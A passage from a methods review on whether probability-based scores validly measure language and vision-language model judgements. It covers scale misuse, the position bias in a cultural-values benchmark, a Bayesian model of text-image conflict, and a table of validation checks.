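Most models' average probabilities were spread across the scale even when their top choices were not. Suppose a model gives the five levels of a scale probabilities near 0.19, 0.20, 0.23, 0.19 and 0.19 on every item. Its average probabilities cover the whole scale, but its top choice is always the middle level. A probability-weighted average, such as the one Licht used, can preserve small differences between items that the top choice hides. But if the probabilities are the same on every item, the average can't distinguish the items either.

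A model can become more accurate without using the scale properly. Gao and colleagues asked JEV 1.13 to rate the politeness of texts, offering it three levels at a time. Spacing the levels further apart raised accuracy from 38.2% to 43.6%, but the model also went from choosing the middle level 22.3% of the time to choosing it 68.3% of the time, although that level was correct only a third of the time. A cluster of ratings at one level can therefore come from the way the model uses the scale. A tester can check for this by changing the number of levels and seeing whether the items stay in the same order.

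### Cultural values

Stable results can also come from a stable bias. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 text-only models on 224 scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action, one expressing a more secular or emancipative value and the other a more religious or obedient one. Each model answered each scenario at least 30 times, and its score was the share of secular or emancipative choices.

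The models' ranking was more stable across roles, topics, two languages and two sampling temperatures than chance would produce. The top and bottom of the ranking changed least, while models in the middle could move by 9 to 14 places between roles. The scores themselves varied considerably. Across all models, they averaged 0.797 when the models judged someone else's behaviour and 0.573 when they acted for a user. Each role had its own scenarios, which may explain some of that difference.

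The main weakness is that the options always appeared in the same order. The researchers could identify the secular or emancipative option automatically in 141 items, and in 129 of these it came second. A model that always chose the second option would score 0.91 on those items even if it had no values. Its score would be the same in every language and at every temperature, and would barely change with the role. A stable ranking therefore cannot rule out a preference for one position. Didenko and colleagues saw no substantial order effect in a pilot study, but did not record the size of any effect. They plan to repeat the test with the options in both orders.

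Even a score without position bias may be a poor predictor of what a model does. Didenko and colleagues cite two earlier studies of text models that compared the models' measured values with their behaviour. Shen and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.3 between a model's values and its ratings of matching actions. Kovač and colleagues found correlations below 0.3 between a model's stated values and its decisions in a donation task.

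### When the text and the image disagree

A recent study with images makes a stronger case that probability scores measure something stable. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four vision-language models 2,765 questions, each with a picture and a short passage that supported different answers. In one example, the passage describes a grey sky and the picture shows a blue one. Neither answer counts as correct, because the aim is to measure which source the model follows.

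Their score $s$ is the length-normalised log-probability of the passage's answer minus that of the picture's answer. It uses the wording of the answers instead of labels. A positive score favours the passage. The researchers measured it with the question alone ($s_0$), with the passage only ($s_T$), with the picture only ($s_V$) and with both. They predicted the last from the other three:

$$\hat{s} = s_0 + \beta_T (s_T - s_0) + \beta_V (s_V - s_0)$$

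The differences in brackets measure how far each source alone shifts the model's preference. The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ measure how much of each shift remains when the model has both sources.

Suppose that the score for the sky question is −1 with the question alone, +3 with the passage and −3 with the picture. The passage shifts the score by +4 and the picture shifts it by −2. If both weights are 1, the predicted score is +1, so the model should answer "grey". If the passage's weight is 0.6 and the picture's is still 1, the predicted score is −0.6, so the model should answer "blue".

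The researchers tested the formula by blurring the pictures and replacing words in the passages at random, each to several degrees. They fitted the weights to cases where at most one source was damaged, then used them to predict the scores on new questions where both were damaged. The predictions explained 80% to 86% of the variance in the scores for three of the models and 69% for Gemma 3, compared with 45% to 61% for a rule that followed the more confident source. The same weights worked almost as well as newly fitted ones when the researchers blacked out pixels and made the passages vaguer instead.

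The formula separates how strong the evidence is from how much weight the model gives it. With undamaged inputs, the passages shifted the scores 1.4 to 3.8 times as much as the pictures did, partly because a passage states its answer outright. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V gave pictures more weight than passages on every dataset. Qwen3.5-4B still leaned towards the passage on one dataset, because the passages there were much stronger evidence. Benchmarks such as VTK-Bench count how often a model follows the text, but that count can't show whether the text was stronger evidence or the model gave it more weight.

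Barua and colleagues also compared their scores with a second readout. They turned a sample of the questions into multiple-choice questions, let the models reason before answering, and asked each question twice, swapping the labels the second time. The models chose the same content both times in 75% to 80% of pairs. In those pairs, the choice matched the one the score implied 75% to 82% of the time. Agreement was 82% to 94% for the third of pairs with the largest scores and 63% to 69% for the third with the smallest. The agreement figures leave out pairs in which swapping the labels changed the answer, so agreement over all the questions would probably be lower.

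The exact form of the answers mattered too. Gemma 3 would write "No" but gave very little probability to the lowercase "no" the researchers scored. In a check of 90 questions, the median combined probability of the tokens that distinguish the two answers rose from about 0.00000003 to 0.60 when the researchers started the reply with "The answer is". Without this check, the scores could have measured a preference for capital letters.

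### Checks that would support a claim about judgement

A tester who wants to claim that a vision-language model judges when "many" is the right word could run these checks:

| Check | What the tester does | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Averages the log-probabilities over all six rotations, then repeats this from a different starting order | The two averages rank the pictures differently |
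| Rewording | Asks which statement is the least accurate | "Many" scores highest on the same pictures as before |
| Second readout | Asks about each statement separately and compares "Yes" with "No" | The two readouts rank the pictures differently |
| Altered images | Removes apples from a photograph and changes nothing else | The score for "many" does not fall |
| Prediction of behaviour | Lets the model describe the pictures freely | The scores do not predict where it writes "many" |

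Reversing the meaning of a statement can expose a general tendency to agree. Didenko and colleagues report a study by Meyer and colleagues that gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 instruction-tuned models. People who agree with a statement usually disagree with its opposite, and their average scores on statements worded in opposite directions had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. In the models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81, so models that agreed more with one set also tended to agree more with the other.

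Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each statement lets the model approve more than one, as people could in VAQUUM. The tester can score each picture by subtracting the log-probability of "No" from that of "Yes", which keeps the differences in degree that written ratings mostly lost. A constant preference for "Yes" raises every picture's score equally, so it does not affect the ranking.

Altered images help identify what the model responds to. If the tester removes half of the apples and the score for "many" falls, the cause could be the larger area of empty background rather than the smaller number of apples. Enlarging the remaining apples to cover the same area as before would help rule this out.

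Barua and colleagues ran versions of most of these checks. They swapped the labels in the second readout, damaged the pictures in several ways, and predicted scores under conditions not used in the fitting. They did not test whether the scores predict what the models do in other tasks. They also scored the wording of the answers, so their success does not automatically carry over to label scores.

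The breadth of the claim should depend on which checks the scores pass. If the scores hold up when the options are reordered and change correctly when the image is altered, but conflict with the model's answers to the separate yes-or-no questions, they may still show which statement the model picks from this particular list. The claim that the model considers "many" accurate would require matching yes-or-no answers, and the claim that it will use the word in its own descriptions would require testing those descriptions.
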